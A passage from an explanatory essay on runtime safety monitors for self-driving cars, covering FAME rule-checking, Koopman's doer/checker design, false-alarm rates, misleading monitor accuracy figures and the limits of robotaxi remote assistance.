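Other monitors check whether the car's behaviour breaks a rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one called FAME, for which engineers translate safety goals into formal rules that a program checks during the drive. The paper presents FAME as an independent safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and as a way to meet ISO/PAS 8800's requirements for monitoring during operation. A rule might be that an object on an open road must not vanish from one moment to the next. This rule would catch a detector that loses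 a lorry halfway through the approach, but not one that never detected the lorry.

In Koopman's 2018 design, a learned "doer" drives the car, and a simple "checker" written in the traditional way keeps it within a region that engineers know to be safe. This can work well for planning and control, but Koopman's diagram of the driving software has only three question marks for the validation of machine learning. If the checker relies on the same perception as the doer, it will approve a path through an obstacle that neither has detected.

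In a more recent article, from 2026, Koopman writes that knowing when to ask for help is far from solved, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Even a good monitor would be hard to use. Suppose dangerous unfamiliar situations arise once every 100,000 km, and the monitor detects 90% of them but also gives a false alarm every 1,000 km. More than 99% of its alarms are then false. If the car braked hard at each alarm, it would far exceed the limit of one false activation per 600,000 km in the invented emergency-braking example. The car therefore has to respond more gently, perhaps by slowing down a little, which may not be enough when the danger is real.

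The 90% would also be difficult to establish. Testers have to choose the unfamiliar inputs, so the result applies only to surprises they could think of, as with the planted errors used to test automatic error grouping. A high overall score can also be misleading. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. The monitor is right 99.99% of the time, but if only ten situations required an intervention, it missed one in five of them.

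A log that records four failures but not their types would hide this. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can be too optimistic even when they try to use such a log cautiously. To record the type of failure, someone has to reconstruct each intervention, as with false activations of an emergency brake.

Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants for many situations the software can't resolve. Koopman thinks robotaxis aren't viable for general use without them, but points out that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene. In 20 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers almost 280 m, so it usually has to stop safely before the assistant can help. A power cut could also leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and the company would need enough assistants for all of them. Remote assistants also can't help if the car doesn't detect the problem, because it won't call them.
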